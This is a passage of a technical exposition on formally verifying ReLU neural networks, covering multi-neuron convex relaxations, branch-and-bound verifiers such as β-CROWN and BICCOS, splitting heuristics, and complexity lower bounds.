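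PRIMA, which Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2022) presented in *PRIMA*, makes joint constraints cheaper by adding one output at a time. It first cuts the diamond at h₁ = 0. In each half, it adds r₂ and merges the cases where the second ReLU is active and inactive:

where h₁ ≤ 0: r₂ ≤ 1 + 0.5(h₂ + h₁)

where h₁ ≥ 0: r₂ ≤ 1 + 0.5(h₂ − h₁)

Next it adds r₁, which is 0 in the first half and h₁ in the second. Both halves then satisfy r₁ + r₂ ≤ 0.5(h₁ + h₂) + 1, so their convex hull does too. PRIMA computes the hulls with an approximate algorithm that is exact in up to three dimensions and takes polynomial time in higher ones. For groups of three on one test network, the algorithm was about 200 times faster than an exact method and produced 44 constraints per group instead of 156, while enclosing only about 5% more volume.

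The time saved allows PRIMA to use many overlapping groups, whereas k-ReLU used a few mostly separate ones. The table gives the number of images certified out of the first 1,000 in each test set, and the average time per image. OptC2V is the slower and more precise of the two verifiers from the 2020 work on single neurons. Its figures come from that work, so its times were measured on a different machine. The last column counts the images for which nobody had found a counterexample.

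| Network | kPoly | OptC2V | PRIMA | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 × 100 neurons | 441 (307 s) | 429 (137 s) | 510 (159 s) | 842 |
| MNIST, 8 × 200 neurons | 506 (464 s) | 528 (3,451 s) | 612 (395 s) | 911 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 347 (477 s) | 436 (55 s) | 640 (51 s) | 733 |
| CIFAR-10, residual, certified training | 245 (91 s) | no result | 248 (1.9 s) | 248 |

PRIMA also refines the bounds on individual neurons and encodes some layers exactly. Müller and colleagues measured these effects separately on 100 images for the 5 × 100 network. Triangles certified 21 images, and joint constraints alone raised this to 28. Refining the neuron bounds with triangles gave 27, while refining them with joint constraints gave 45. Adding exact encodings raised this to 60. The techniques work better together because tighter bounds on a group's inputs produce tighter joint constraints.

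On larger networks, a small improvement in the bound can take much more time. Müller and colleagues bounded the average steering error of a driving network with 107,032 neurons when every pixel can change by up to 2/255 of its range. PRIMA lowered the certified bound from 18.35 to 17.05 degrees, but increased the time per image from 2.4 to 240 seconds. The largest average error an attack produced was 11.46 degrees.

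### Why larger groups are not enough

Joint constraints are exact in the running example because the possible pairs (r₁, r₂) fill a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), which is already convex. Subtracting 1 from the input of each ReLU is enough to change this:

r₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

r₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1)

The two ReLU inputs now add up to 2x₁ − 2, which is never positive, so at most one ReLU can be active. The possible output pairs form an L, with one arm from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and the other from (0, 0) to (0, 1). If the next layer computes the smaller of the two outputs, which a ReLU network can do as r₂ − ReLU(r₂ − r₁), the true result is always 0. But a convex set that contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) must also contain (0.5, 0.5), where the smaller output is 0.5. If the verifier handles the layers separately, no convex relaxation can give an upper bound below 0.5, however many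 neurons it groups. Multiplying the final weight by 1,000 raises the error to 500.

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) proved a general theorem of this kind in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*. For any convex polytope X of inputs (a bounded region with flat sides) with more than one point, and any error T > 0, there is a ReLU network whose computed lower bound is at least T below its true minimum on X, and another whose computed upper bound is at least T above its true maximum, even if the verifier uses the exact convex hull of every layer.

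A verifier could instead take the convex hull of several consecutive layers at once. Mao and colleagues proved that this fails too if the number of layers is a fixed fraction of the network's depth, for any fraction below 1. Their proof takes a bad network and separates its two parts with layers that only copy their input. With enough of these layers, no block that the verifier treats jointly covers both parts. A convex hull of the whole network would give exact bounds, but *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* points out that computing it is no easier than the original verification problem.

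The theorem extends to smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid. Mao and colleagues checked all their proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language. They conclude that convex relaxations can be only one component of a complete verifier. In the L-shaped example, splitting the input set at x₂ = 0 is enough, because one of the two ReLUs is then inactive throughout each half.

### Different networks for the same function

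The results so far concern a network that someone hands to the verifier. Two networks that compute the same function can differ greatly in how easy they are to analyse. Consider the function that equals 1 for x ≤ 0, falls along a straight line to 0 at x = 1, and stays at 0. Both of these networks compute it:

A(x) = ReLU(1 − x) − ReLU(−x)

B(x) = ReLU(1 − ReLU(x))

For x in [−1, 1], the true range is [0, 1]. Interval analysis of A subtracts [0, 1] from [0, 2] and returns [−1, 2]. For B, it finds that ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1] and returns the exact range.

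Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, proved that a network like B exists, to any desired accuracy, for every continuous function on a closed and bounded domain. Let f be such a function with one output, and choose any δ > 0. Then there is a single ReLU network n such that, for every box in the domain,

[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ n#(box) ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ]

where l and u are the true minimum and maximum of f on the box and n# is the interval analysis of n. Suppose f is the margin by which the correct class leads. If this margin stays above δ on a box, the interval bound stays above 0 and proves robustness. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extends the theorem from ReLUs to a wide class of activation functions.

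The theorem lets its user choose the network, so it is consistent with the poor results that intervals give on trained networks. A verifier must use the weights that training produced, which may resemble A more than B. The theorem also gives no practical way to find the better network. The construction divides the range of f into thin horizontal slices and builds each slice out of bumps on a grid over the input space. The network clips every slice, so an imprecise slice can add only a small error, and only the few slices near the true minimum and maximum can be imprecise. For an image of 784 pixels, a grid with three values per pixel has about 10³⁷⁴ points. Baader and colleagues describe their result as purely one of existence. They write that if training fails to find a certifiable network, either the network was too small or the optimiser did not succeed.

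The small error δ is also necessary. Work on intervals, including *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021), found that for some convex, piecewise-linear functions of one variable, no ReLU network that computes the function can be analyzed exactly with intervals. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller et al., 2023) extended the question to the other common relaxations. More precise relaxations can handle more functions of one variable exactly, and can allow exponentially more networks for the same function. With several variables, however, even the triangle relaxation cannot exactly analyze any ReLU network that computes certain convex functions that are non-decreasing in every input.

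The maximum of two numbers is one of these functions. On [0, 1]², a network can compute it as

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The triangle gives an upper bound of 1.5, but the true maximum is 1. No other ReLU network that computes the same function has exact triangle bounds on every box in the domain. Relating the ReLU to x₂ as well as its own input solves the problem. Because x₁ ≤ 1, the ReLU's output is at most 1 − x₂, so the sum is at most 1. Mao and colleagues extend this to the maximum of any number of inputs by nesting the same step.

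They also prove that for any ReLU network and any one convex polytope X, there is a network that computes the same outputs on X and whose layer-by-layer convex hulls give exact bounds. The proof appends a few neurons that clip the output to its true range. In the original two-neuron example, the new output would be

2 − ReLU(2 − y)

This equals y for every allowed input, since y never exceeds 2. Adding the clipping neurons requires already knowing the true maximum, so the method cannot help to find it. On one fixed box, the clipping works just as well for intervals, although Mao and colleagues present the theorem as an advantage over single-neuron relaxations. Interval analysis puts y in [0, 4], so 2 − y lies in [−2, 2], its ReLU in [0, 2] and the new output in [0, 2], which is exact. The maximum of two numbers is stronger evidence for the advantage, because a richer relaxation computes it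 exactly on every box and the triangle relaxation cannot.

### Complete abstractions and complete verifiers

Abstract interpretation has its own notion of completeness, which describes when an abstraction loses nothing that matters for the result. For intervals, write A(S) for the smallest box that contains a set S. The abstraction is complete for a function f if, for every S,

A(f(S)) = A(f(A(S)))

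The left side is the box around the exact result, while the right side replaces S by a box before applying f. *Local Completeness Logic on Kleene Algebra with Tests* (2022) calls this property global completeness because it must hold for all sets.

Intervals are complete for a layer of ReLUs but not for addition. In the running example, the possible pairs (r₁, r₂) form a triangle, on which r₁ + r₂ ranges over [0, 2]. The smallest box containing the triangle is [0, 2]², on which r₁ + r₂ ranges over [0, 4].

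Local completeness requires the equation to hold only for one given set. Suppose x₂ is fixed at 0 while x₁ still ranges over [−1, 1]. Then r₁ and r₂ are always equal and range over [0, 1], so their sum ranges over [0, 2]. The box [0, 1]² also contains pairs where they differ, but its sums have the same range, so addition is locally complete on the original set. Researchers introduced the local version because global completeness is hard to achieve even for simple programs.

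Local completeness also explains the difference between networks A and B. According to *Elusive but Coverable* (2026), an analysis can skip the abstraction between two steps without changing the result if the second step is locally complete on the output of the first. This condition depends on how the programmer divides the computation into steps, so the precision of an analysis depends on the code as well as the function it computes.

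A complete verifier can use an incomplete abstraction, because it can split the inputs until loose bounds are enough to decide each part. Even a complete abstraction may not give a verdict. For the earlier network with two scores around the input (1, 0.3), interval analysis with ε = 0.2 returned the smallest possible box around the scores, so it was complete in the abstract-interpretation sense here, but the verdict was still "unknown".

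## How splitting into cases makes a verifier complete

Branch and bound makes an incomplete verifier complete by dividing any problem that its bounds cannot settle into smaller problems with tighter bounds. Most complete verifiers now use it, including α,β-CROWN. For a ReLU network, the algorithm has five steps:

1. Bound: compute a bound on the output for the current set of inputs, using linear bounds or another incomplete method.
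2. Test: if the bound proves the property, close this subproblem.
3. Search for a counterexample: otherwise, run the network on promising inputs from the set, such as the one where the bound is worst. If one of them breaks the property, stop with the verdict "violated".
4. Choose a split: pick an unstable ReLU and create two subproblems, one in which its input is at most 0 and one in which it is at least 0.
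5. Recurse: return to step 1 with each subproblem. When none is left, the verdict is "holds".

In the two-neuron example, the verifier must prove that y = r₁ + r₂ never exceeds 2.5. Linear bounds over the whole input square give y ≤ 3. The bound is highest where x₁ = 1, but the network's output there is 2, so the verifier has neither a proof nor a counterexample. It then splits on h₁ = x₁ + x₂.

If h₁ ≤ 0, then r₁ = 0 and

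y = r₂ ≤ 0.5h₂ + 1 ≤ 2

which closes the first case. If h₁ ≥ 0, then r₁ = h₁ and

y = h₁ + r₂ ≤ h₁ + 0.5h₂ + 1 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 ≤ 3

This bound is no better than before, because the second neuron is still unstable. Splitting on h₂ = x₁ − x₂ gives

h₁ ≥ 0 and h₂ ≤ 0: y = h₁ ≤ 2

h₁ ≥ 0 and h₂ ≥ 0: y = h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁ ≤ 2

The finished tree has three leaves, which together cover the whole square, so the property holds. Each leaf has a bound of 2, the true maximum, so the same tree would also prove that y never exceeds 2.

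### Why the search ends

Suppose n ReLUs are unstable at the start. Each split fixes one of them, so no path through the tree has more than n splits, and the tree has at most 2ⁿ leaves. Once every ReLU is fixed, the network is a single affine function on a region defined by linear inequalities, and a linear program finds the exact maximum there. Either that maximum satisfies the property or the input that attains it is a real counterexample, so the result cannot be "unknown".

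The tree can become enormous before that happens. For example, suppose a network adds up the outputs of 50 separate copies of the two-neuron network, each with its own two inputs. The true maximum is 100, but linear bounds give 150. If the property is that the total never exceeds 100.5, each leaf has to settle all 50 copies, because every unsettled copy adds 1 to the bound. Each copy needs three cases, so the tree has at least 3⁵⁰ leaves, or about 7 × 10²³, even though the network has only 100 ReLUs. Adding the joint constraint r₁ + r₂ ≤ 0.5(h₁ + h₂) + 1 for each copy removes the excess and proves the property without splitting, so better bounds can save far more work than faster splitting.

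No method is likely to avoid all hard cases. As Singh and colleagues note, verifying the robustness of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so an algorithm that always finishes in polynomial time exists only if P = NP.

Smooth activation functions remove the guarantee that splitting ends. The sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), is curved everywhere except at isolated points, so it remains curved on every piece of its input range, however small. For example, σ(x) + σ(−x) always equals 1. To prove that the sum never exceeds 1, a verifier would need upper lines that coincide with both curves. No straight line coincides with either curve on any piece, so the verifier could split forever. Proving that the sum never exceeds 1.01 takes a finite number of pieces, because the gap between line and curve shrinks along with the piece. Singh and colleagues write that verification is, in general, undecidable for networks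 that are not built from ReLUs.

Splitting still tightens the bounds of such networks, but the verifier has to decide where to cut. A ReLU has an obvious cutting point at 0, whereas the best point on a smooth curve depends on the curve and the input range. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents GenBaB, which optimises cutting points in advance and stores them in a lookup table. To choose which neuron to split, GenBaB uses existing linear bounds to estimate the improvement with little computation. It also handles computations beyond ordinary networks, such as the power-flow equations of an electricity grid.

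### Splitting the inputs

A verifier can also split the input region itself. In the example, cutting the range of x₁ at 0 and then cutting the upper half at 0.5 gives three boxes:

| Range of x₁ | Linear upper bound on y |
|---|---|
| [−1, 0] | 1.33 |
| [0, 0.5] | 1.8 |
| [0.5, 1] | 2.4 |

All three bounds are below 2.5, so splitting the inputs also takes three leaves. But splitting the inputs can't prove that y never exceeds 2. Any box around the corner (1, 1), however small, contains inputs with h₂ above 0 and inputs with h₂ below 0. The upper line for the second ReLU is then too high at the corner, where y is exactly 2, so the bound always exceeds 2. Splitting neurons proves this property with the same three leaves as before.

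Input splitting works best with few inputs and large input regions. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks have only five inputs, and halving the range of one can tighten the bounds on every neuron. Each part is still a box, so the verifier needs no extra constraints and can analyse any activation function in the same way. A network that classifies CIFAR-10 images has 3,072 inputs. Halving the range of one hardly changes the bounds, and halving every range would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes. For image classifiers, verifiers therefore usually split neurons, which lets them concentrate on the few that loosen the bound most.

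Properties that compare two executions call for a third kind of split. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) pairs corresponding neurons from each execution and splits on whether the difference between them is positive or negative.

### Carrying a split into bound propagation

Splitting on h₁ ≥ 0 replaces a ReLU with a linear function and restricts the inputs to those with x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0. Ordinary back-substitution uses the linear function but ignores the input restriction because, as *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains, it bounds each neuron independently. The proof above still succeeded because its bounds held on the whole square.

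Proving that y is never less than x₁ is harder. If both neurons are active, y − x₁ = 2x₁ − x₁ = x₁, and the minimum of x₁ over the square is −1. A verifier that ignores the constraints defining this case can't prove the property, and no ReLU is left to split. But the case contains only inputs with x₁ ≥ 0, because h₁ and h₂ are both nonnegative and h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁.

Earlier complete verifiers passed the constraints to a linear programming solver, which is slow. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, use multipliers instead. Wherever h₁ ≥ 0, subtracting βh₁ from an expression can only lower it, for any β ≥ 0. A lower bound on the new expression over the whole square is therefore also a lower bound on the original one within the case. With one multiplier for each of the two constraints,

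y − x₁ ≥ x₁ − β₁h₁ − β₂h₂

= (1 − β₁ − β₂)x₁ − (β₁ − β₂)x₂

The minimum over the square is −1 when both multipliers are 0, −0.5 when both are 0.25, and 0 when both are 0.5. The minimum of 0 proves the property for this case. Multipliers of 0.5 also give a minimum of 0 for the other three combinations of active and inactive neurons. For a constraint h ≤ 0, the verifier adds βh instead of subtracting it.

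In a deep network, β-CROWN adds these terms at each layer during back-substitution and tunes the multipliers together with the slopes α. Every allowed value of the multipliers and slopes gives a sound bound. Wang and colleagues proved that, for fixed bounds on the hidden neurons, the best α and β give exactly the same answer as the linear program. β-CROWN can also tune the hidden bounds, which sometimes gives a tighter result than the linear program.

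The multipliers also let the verifier detect combinations of splits that no input satisfies. If the input to each ReLU in the example were 1.5 lower, the two ReLU inputs would add up to 2x₁ − 3, which is at most −1, so they could never both be positive. In the case that assumes they are, each increase of 1 in both multipliers raises the lower bound by at least 1, so the bound grows without limit and the verifier can discard the case. CROWN without multipliers cannot detect impossible cases, so combining it with splitting does not by itself give a complete verifier.

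On 100 properties of a small CIFAR-10 network, branch and bound with linear programming took 2,368 seconds on average and visited about 1,000 branches. β-CROWN, using the same rule for choosing splits, took 226 seconds and visited about 510,000. Part of the difference is that β-CROWN runs on a GPU and the older solver did not, but being able to use a GPU is one of the method's main advantages.

Case splitting also certified more images than PRIMA's joint constraints. On the MNIST network with five layers of 100 neurons, β-CROWN certified 699 of 1,000 images and PRIMA certified 510. On the small convolutional MNIST network, β-CROWN certified 727, while PRIMA certified 598 in Wang and colleagues' comparison and 640 in Müller and colleagues' results. For the first network, Wang and colleagues spent up to 80% of the time computing tighter bounds on the hidden neurons with an integer programming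 solver, so only the second result comes from β-CROWN's own bounds.

### Integer programming and SMT

Mixed-integer programming optimises a linear expression in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable ReLU gets a variable z, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. For an input range [l, u], the constraints are

r ≥ 0, r ≥ h, r ≤ uz, r ≤ h − l(1 − z)

Setting z = 0 forces r to be 0, and setting z = 1 forces r to equal h, so the encoding is exact. If z can take any value between 0 and 1, the same constraints describe the triangle relaxation. An integer programming solver starts with this looser problem, then picks a variable with a fractional value and tries 0 and 1 separately. This is branch and bound on the ReLUs, with a linear program as the bounding step. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN still uses this method for smaller networks, with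 hidden-layer bounds from α-CROWN.

Reluplex and its successor Marabou use satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combines logical search with arithmetic. They look for a counterexample by setting ReLUs to active or inactive, and backtrack when the resulting linear constraints have no solution. An SMT solver can also record the choices that led to a contradiction. For example, if neurons 1 and 3 cannot both be inactive, the solver stores the rule "1 or 3 is active" and never tries that combination again. NeuralSAT, which placed fourth in the 2026 competition, uses DPLL(T), the standard design for SMT solvers.

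In 2018, Rudy Bunel and colleagues described these approaches as forms of branch and bound. All of them are complete because a ReLU network has finitely many activation patterns, and each pattern leaves a linear problem. They differ in how they compute bounds and in what information they keep from finished branches.

### Cutting planes

A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear inequality that removes impossible combinations from a relaxation without removing any real solution. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) introduces GCP-CROWN, which takes cuts from an integer programming solver and gives each one a multiplier in the back-substitution, much as β-CROWN does for splits. The cuts can relate neurons from different layers. But for large networks, the solver may not produce any cuts within the time limit.

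BICCOS, which Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025) present in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, derives cuts from the search tree itself. A closed subproblem contains no counterexample, so the verifier can exclude it everywhere else. If the bounds prove the property when neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive, any counterexample must satisfy

z₁ + z₃ ≥ 1

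This is the arithmetic version of the rule that an SMT solver stores. It achieves little on its own, because the remaining branches of the same tree already differ from the closed branch in at least one split.

BICCOS therefore checks whether a proof used unnecessary splits. In the running example, the second leaf to close had h₁ ≥ 0 and h₂ ≤ 0, which gives the cut z₁ ≤ z₂. But h₂ ≤ 0 alone is enough, since then y = r₁ ≤ 0.5h₁ + 1 ≤ 2. Dropping the split on h₁ gives the stronger cut z₂ = 1, which also applies in branches where h₁ is inactive or still undecided. In larger trees, BICCOS ranks the splits on a closed path by how much each one improved the bound, tries removing the least useful, and computes the bound again. If the proof still succeeds, it keeps the shorter cut and tries to shorten it further.

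Two changes to the search produce more of these cuts. BICCOS first grows several shallow trees with different splits, so a cut from one tree can close branches in another. After a short time, it keeps only the tree it has expanded most often. It then searches that tree level by level, because a leaf near the root depends on fewer splits and gives a more general cut.

Zhou and colleagues tested BICCOS on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks with 14 to 32 million parameters, on which the solver's cuts had not helped. BICCOS verified 125 properties on CIFAR-100 and 140 on TinyImageNet, compared with 119 and 135 for β-CROWN.

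### Clipping

*Clip-and-Verify* reuses linear bounds that the verifier has computed. At the root of the running example, relaxed clipping uses the bound y ≤ x₁ + 2 to shrink the input box to x₁ ∈ [0.5, 1], the same box that CORA's refinement reached from a zonotope. The new linear bound on this smaller box is 2.4, which proves the property without a split.

Relaxed clipping cannot shrink the square using the constraint h₁ ≤ 0. The constraint cuts the square along a diagonal, but the remaining triangle still touches all four sides, so the smallest box around it is the original square. Complete clipping uses the constraint directly to tighten the bounds of individual neurons. For example, the maximum of a neuron's input x₁ + 0.5x₂ is 1.5 on the square but only 0.5 on the triangle. With a single constraint, complete clipping finds this maximum exactly by sorting the inputs, without calling a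 solver. With several constraints, it optimises one multiplier at a time. In one test, a round took 0.0028 seconds, compared with 2.47 seconds for a commercial solver limited to ten iterations.

The next table compares the two methods on three benchmarks that α,β-CROWN solves by splitting inputs. Relaxed clipping here works on both halves after each split, using the constraint from before the split. Times are totals for all verified properties.

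| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 7.2 million subproblems, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| Stability of neural controllers | 142 million, 115 s | 66 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| Networks in computer systems | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

Complete clipping always leaves the fewest subproblems, but on the last benchmark the extra work per subproblem makes it slower than not clipping. It helps most on hard problems. It proved one quadrotor controller stable in 29 hours, while relaxed clipping and the version without clipping were still running after three days.

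On image classifiers, clipping uses the constraints from neuron splits and combines with cuts. The *Clip-and-Verify* experiments reran the earlier methods on the same hardware, with these percentages of properties verified:

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | BICCOS with clipping | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarial training | 71.0 | 71.5 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
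| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 47.0 | 49.5 | 51.0 | 51.5 | 65.0 |
| CIFAR-10, oval22 benchmark | 66.7 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 90.0 | 96.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5 | no result | 60.5 | 65.5 | 84.0 |
| TinyImageNet | 67.5 | no result | 69.0 | 72.0 | 78.5 |

The second row is less favourable to BICCOS than Zhou and colleagues' own experiment, where BICCOS verified 54.5%. Clipping also works with GenBaB's splits on other activation functions. On a small vision transformer, clipping raised the share of verified properties from 59% to 61% and halved the average time.

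### Choosing the next split

A poor split near the root can double the work without tightening the bounds on either half. *Learning to Split* (2025), which trains a splitting rule by reinforcement learning, illustrates this with a toy network where splitting one neuron closes a branch immediately and splitting another closes neither branch.

The common rule, BaBSR, uses the current bounds to estimate how much splitting each neuron would improve the result, and picks the neuron with the highest estimate. Filtered smart branching (FSB) uses the same estimates to shortlist splits, then tries each one and measures the improvement. In Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, replacing BaBSR with FSB reduced the average number of branches from about 510,000 to 208,000 and the time from 226 to 118 seconds.

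Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, look two splits ahead instead of one. Looking ahead is slow, so they do it only for the first five levels of the tree or the first five rounds of splitting. In Marabou, they score a split by how many other neurons it stabilises. If it stabilises a neurons in one half and b in the other, the score is

ab / (a + b + 1)

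This favours balanced splits. Stabilising five neurons in each half scores 2.3, while stabilising nine in one half and one in the other scores 0.8. Lookahead also yields facts that the verifier can keep, since a neuron that is active in both halves of a trial split must be active in the original problem.

The benefit of lookahead depended on the verifier. On one benchmark, Marabou with BaBSR solved 47 of 235 problems with lookahead and 30 without it. On the MNIST networks the changes were small, and in two of the eight comparisons lookahead solved slightly fewer problems. With lookahead, α,β-CROWN, which already used FSB, solved the problems that needed splitting 15% to 24% faster, but it solved only two more out of 1,072.

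### Ordering the tree

If a property holds, a verifier has to prove it on every leaf, so the order in which it visits them matters only when branches share information, as in BICCOS. If the property is false, a good order can lead to a counterexample much sooner. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared α,β-CROWN with Oliva, a verifier that searches the most suspicious branches first. On 500 problems, Oliva found 44 counterexamples and certified 284 properties, while α,β-CROWN found 7 counterexamples and certified 364 properties.

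A standard verifier computes a new bound after every split along a path until the bound proves the property. Ren and colleagues' method, BMiner, skips some of these computations by making several splits at once. Since the bound usually improves with each split, BMiner can predict how many splits the proof will need. If the bound misses its target by 10 at the root and by 6 after four splits, BMiner extrapolates linearly and predicts success after ten. It tries ten splits, corrects its estimate, and then uses binary search to find the first point on the path where the proof succeeds. It still has to verify the opposite half of every split up to that point, so skipping ahead leaves no inputs unchecked.

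The prediction works because the bounds rarely get worse. In α,β-CROWN's trees, the bound never worsened along 97% to 99% of paths for four of the five networks tested, and along 72% for the other. BMiner took 17% to 29% less time on average than α,β-CROWN, depending on the network. The best case was 45% faster and the worst 17% slower. BMiner certified 373 properties, nine more than α,β-CROWN, and found five more counterexamples. A simpler version that doubles its step each time, without predicting, saved only about 4% of the time on most networks.

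BMiner helps most on long paths, because checking every step is already fast when most paths are short. On paths of 16 to 40 splits in one problem, it computed about 6 bounds per path, while the doubling version computed about 11. Ren and colleagues ran all the tools on an eight-core processor and left a GPU version for later work. The savings may be smaller on a GPU, where α,β-CROWN bounds many subproblems at once.

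## What precise and complete verification costs

Joint constraints, cuts and better splitting rules all shrink the search, but its worst case is still exponential. Complexity theory gives strong reasons to think that no algorithm can avoid this.

### A logic problem written as a network

Katz and colleagues proved in the Reluplex paper that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Their proof turns 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, into a network verification problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three variables or negated variables, such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause true.

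The 2026 verification competition included a benchmark based on the same idea, SAT ReLU, which Ladner and colleagues describe. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs between 0 and 1, one hidden layer of c + 2v neurons, and two outputs. The following construction gives a network of that size. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The clause above becomes the neuron

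ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃)

which outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The first output of the network is

y₁ = 1 − (sum of all clause neurons)

so y₁ reaches 1 only if every clause is true. Fractional inputs would break this encoding. If every input is 0.5, the three terms of any clause add up to 1.5, so every clause neuron outputs 0 even when the formula has no solution. The second output detects such inputs:

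y₂ = sum over all i of (ReLU(xᵢ) − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1))

Each term is 0 at xᵢ = 0 and xᵢ = 1, and positive in between. The property to verify is that no input gives both y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. Any counterexample is a solution of the formula, and a proof of the property shows that the formula has no solution. A complete verifier that always finished in polynomial time would therefore solve 3-SAT, and every other problem in NP, in polynomial time.

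NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where a "yes" answer can be checked quickly given a short hint. The NP-complete question here is whether a counterexample exists. The hint is a list of the ReLUs that are active at the counterexample. Given that list, a single linear program can find the counterexample. Nobody knows a comparable hint for showing that the property holds. A finished branch-and-bound tree proves it, but the tree can be exponentially large.

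NP-completeness describes how the time to solve the hardest problems grows with their size, but it doesn't give a size at which they become too slow to solve. Four tools in the competition solved all 100 SAT ReLU problems, whose formulas have at most 100 variables.

### Few inputs or few layers

Many networks in control systems have only a handful of inputs, which might make them easier to verify. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and computes a single affine function on each, so a verifier can list the regions and solve a linear program for each one. With d inputs, ℓ − 1 hidden layers and at most n neurons per hidden layer, there are at most about n^((ℓ−1)d) regions. For the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, this bound is 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹. That is far fewer than the 10⁹⁰ activation patterns of 300 ReLUs,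 but still far too many to list.

A much better algorithm would take time f(d) · poly(N), where d is the number of inputs, N is the size of the network's description, and f can be any function. Adding inputs could then multiply the running time but would not raise the power of N. Problems that have such an algorithm are called fixed-parameter tractable and form the class FPT. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, proved that verification has no such algorithm unless FPT equals W[1], a class that contains it. The standard hard problem in W[1] is Clique, which asks whether a graph contains k vertices that are all connected to each other. Trying every set of k vertices takes about nᵏ steps on a graph with n vertices. The belief that no algorithm can confine k to a separate factor f(k) plays much the same role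 in parameterized complexity as P ≠ NP does elsewhere.

The proof turns a version of Clique into a network with one hidden layer and a number of inputs proportional to the clique size k. The verifier only has to decide whether the network ever outputs a positive number. Each further layer moves the problem one level up a hierarchy of complexity classes (W[1], W[2], ...) that researchers presume to be increasingly hard. Fixing the number of inputs doesn't help if the depth can grow, because the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single input.

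Froese and colleagues also proved that even approximating a network's maximum output within any constant factor is NP-hard. Incomplete verifiers avoid this result because they don't guarantee how close their bounds are. Some related questions are easier. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) showed that deciding whether a single ReLU layer ever maps two different inputs to the same output is fixed-parameter tractable in the input dimension.

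### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Froese and colleagues also claimed that listing the regions is essentially the best possible method. Their claim relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. ETH is the conjecture that, for some constant ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in time 2^(εn).

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm that refutes ETH. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) reports that both algorithms count the solutions of a 3-SAT formula in time 2^O(n log log n / √log n), and that this exponent eventually falls below εn for every ε > 0. Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass followed in November with a more elementary refutation. The table shows how this affects what is known about verification.

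| Claim | What it depends on | After the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete | Nothing unproved | Stands |
| No complete verifier always finishes in polynomial time | P ≠ NP | Unaffected |
| No algorithm takes time f(d) · poly(N) | FPT ≠ W[1] | Unaffected |
| No algorithm takes time 2^o(n) for n ReLUs | ETH | Loses its support, but a slightly weaker bound has other support |
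| Listing the regions is essentially optimal | ETH | Loses its support, but could regain it from a new hypothesis |

The third claim survives. ETH implies FPT ≠ W[1], but nobody has shown the converse, so FPT and W[1] may still differ now that ETH is false. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, uses the assumption that they differ to recover many bounds previously derived from ETH.

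For the fourth claim, Brunner and colleagues propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, a conjecture that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt published in 1990. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm solves logical formulas of length L in time 2^(L^(1−ε)), for any ε > 0. This rules out an exponent of L^0.99 but allows L / log L, so the hypothesis is consistent with the new algorithms. Brunner and colleagues prove a general rule for transferring such bounds from 3-SAT to other problems. The 3-SAT encoding turns a formula with v variables and c clauses into a network with c + 2v hidden neurons, which is at most twice the number of variables and clauses combined. By their rule, if the Satisfiability Hypothesis is true, no verifier can always finish in time 2^(n^0.99) · poly(N) on networks with n ReLUs.

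A hypothesis that Stefan Szeider proposed after the refutation could restore the fifth claim. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm running in 2^o(k log k) time can find a clique with one vertex in each row of a graph whose vertices form a k-by-k grid. According to Molter, this implies that no algorithm solves Clique in time f(k) · n^o(k). Froese and colleagues start from a version of Clique and keep the number of inputs proportional to k, so their bound should follow too.

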